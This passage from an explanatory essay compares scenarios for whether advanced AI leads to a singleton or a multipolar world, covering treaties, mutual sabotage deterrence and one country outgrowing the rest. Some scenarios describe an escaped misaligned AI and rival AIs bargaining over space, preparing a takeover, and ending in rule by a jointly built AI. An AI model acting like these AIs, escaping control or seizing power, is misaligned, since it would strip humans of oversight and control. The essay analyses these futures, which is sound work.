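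China's AI takes 50 percent of space, the escaped AI takes 25 percent, and the American AI accepts the remaining 25 percent on behalf of the United States and its allies. Although the American side is stronger, it accepts this split because a war would kill huge numbers of people and it would rather have a quarter for certain than risk losing everything.

At first no machine can enforce this bargain, because the necessary chips don't exist yet. Governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and send inspectors to watch the rest. The two misaligned AIs are ready to attempt a takeover if the treaty fails. During these months the world is multipolar, and each side cooperates only because the alternative looks worse. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips. From then on, the world is probably a singleton.

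The AIs aren't entirely sure that they have built their bargain into Consensus-1 correctly. If they made a mistake, they might have created a singleton with goals that none of them chose. In a comment published with the scenario, Kokotajlo said the events felt a bit too fast and too optimistic, although similar things happen quite often in his team's exercises.

### Sabotage and slowdown

A world of rivals might also last without any common enforcer. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that tries to build an AI powerful enough to dominate everyone else can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, for example with cyberattacks. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. The paper contrasts this deterrence with proposals that one state should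 use superintelligence to seize a "strategic monopoly".

Each capable state can block the others' attempts to dominate by sabotaging their AI projects, but none can give the others orders. This arrangement is clearly multipolar in Bostrom's sense, but it lasts only while sabotage works. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile attacks and become dangerously unstable. It also argues that deterrence would probably slow AI progress instead of stopping it for good, so a world that is multipolar now may not stay that way.

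*AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 proposal by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, would have the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway growth in AI capabilities, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Superintelligence would arrive in 2040, after a decade spent making it safe, spreading its power widely and keeping the process reversible. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that under the plan, several companies in several countries would continue to develop AI slowly.

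The deal would include inspections but, at least at first, nothing strong enough to overrule the US or Chinese government. If either government could resume racing at will, the world would be multipolar, however well the two got along. Reversibility makes a multipolar outcome more likely, because a process that people can undo probably lets the strongest parties withdraw.

### Outgrowing everyone else

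A country might also pull ahead without threatening anybody. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), asks whether the leader in AI could come to produce more than 99 percent of the world's output. If AI and robots can do all the work, a country can invest its output in more workers, who produce more output. Its growth rate might then rise as its economy gets bigger. Davidson illustrates this with a formula for output after t years:

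Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. Suppose the leader starts with 60 units and the rest of the world, trading as a bloc, starts with 40. If k is 1/6000, the leader grows by about 1 percent in the first year and the bloc by about 0.7 percent.

| Years | Leader | Everyone else | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
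| 90 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives the leader infinite output in year 100, so real growth would have to slow down before then. The formula also puts a leader with less than half of world output at a disadvantage. The United States produces about a quarter, so a trading bloc of all other countries would outgrow it. Davidson thinks it quite plausible that a lead in AI could raise the American share above half.

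His main doubt is whether other countries would copy the leader's technology. American companies would compete to sell AI services abroad, and foreign factories would use those services to build robots. Preventing this would take a large, coordinated government effort. A US-led bloc trying to exclude authoritarian countries might make that effort, or a small group that had seized power might.

A country that was ahead in technology could make its advantage permanent by claiming most of the solar system. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so the country would stay ahead even after the others caught up.

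A bloc that outgrew the rest might also split. Davidson thinks its members might fear, as Bostrom's conspirators do, that a majority would later shut out the others. A national government could stop part of its economy from breaking away, but an alliance might need a shared ideology or AI systems that enforced its members' promises to stay together. A dominant alliance is therefore weaker evidence of a single agency than a dominant country.

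Davidson deliberately leaves out military intervention, which may decide the outcome. A commenter on LessWrong thought that even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow the world if other countries did not attack it or impose a very strong embargo. Davidson presents outgrowing the world only as a route to a decisive strategic advantage, and a country that could not disarm its nuclear rivals would not have that advantage, however large its economy.

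### The outcomes compared

The table compares the worlds on the same questions. Where a story leaves out something important, the last column gives what the answer depends on.

| Outcome | Who decides? | Who can block? | Who can leave? | Who enforces? | Author's label | On Bostrom's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state gains control | The leading state | Nobody | Nobody | The leading state | Unipolar | Singleton |
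| Joint data centre | Nuclear-armed states, through one AI | Not specified | Not specified | The AI | Multipolar | Singleton, if no member has a veto or an exit |
| Coalition builds AGI first | The project's board | Outsiders, if they act early | Depends on the agreement | The project's AI | World government | Singleton, if members can't take back control |
| Leader gives up its advantage | All humans, roughly equally | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Multipolar | Depends on whether one institution combines their input |
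| Treaty enforced by AIs | Nations, within the treaty | No nation | No nation | The AIs | Multipolar | Singleton, if the AIs act as one |
| Race ending | Consensus-1 | Nobody | Nobody | Consensus-1 | AI takeover | Singleton |
| Slowdown ending | A US-led government on Earth, two AIs in space | Nobody | Nobody | Consensus-1 | World government under US control | Singleton, with Consensus-1 at the top |
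| Three AIs divide space | Each AI in its own share | Nobody, once most chips run Consensus-1 | Nobody, after that point | Consensus-1 | Resource-sharing deal | Multipolar at first, then a singleton |
| Mutual sabotage | Each state | Any state able to sabotage | Any state | Each state for itself | Deterrence | Multipolar |
| Verified slowdown | The United States and China, with others | Either of the two | Probably either of the two | The parties, through inspections | International deal | Multipolar |
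| One country outgrows the rest | Each government, under economic pressure | Rivals it can't disarm | Countries willing to lose trade | Nobody worldwide | Route to a decisive strategic advantage | Multipolar until the leader can overrule its rivals |

When two people disagree about whether a scenario is a singleton or a cooperative multipolar world, they can test whether the disagreement is about words by asking what would happen if a strong member tried to leave. If they give the same answer but use different labels, the disagreement is about words, because they are counting different things.

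The joint data centre is the clearest example, since nine nations control it but a count of agencies may find only one. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world, so a single superintelligence in charge would rule out the label. *The Polarity Problem*, the source of the attack and defence model, also counts AIs. A world with one dominant nation and several powerful AIs that could resist one another could be unipolar if nations are counted and multipolar if AIs are.

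Whether one country can pull permanently ahead is a question of fact that no choice of definition could settle. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* assumes that the best AI also produces the fastest improvements in AI, so the leader's advantage keeps growing until it is decisive. Davidson thinks copying might prevent that. RAND, an American research organisation, sets out the same two possibilities and notes that the debate often rests on competing intuitions.

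The slowdown ending involves both kinds of disagreement. Whether two AIs could build an enforcer that neither can corrupt is a factual question that nobody can answer yet. If they could, whether people called the result American hegemony or the rule of Consensus-1 would depend on whether they were thinking of the Earth or of everything within reach.

The choice of terms can also change a forecast. On Bostrom's definition, the 17 percent for a unipolar outcome would count towards singletons. Some or all of the 25 percent for multipolar outcomes might count too, since most of those stories end with a jointly controlled AI or a treaty that AIs enforce. So might some of the 58 percent for catastrophe, because the post's author accepts that a superintelligence could produce a unipolar or multipolar world after destroying or disempowering humanity, but classifies both as catastrophes. The same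 estimates are therefore compatible with a singleton probability anywhere from about 17 percent to nearly 100 percent.
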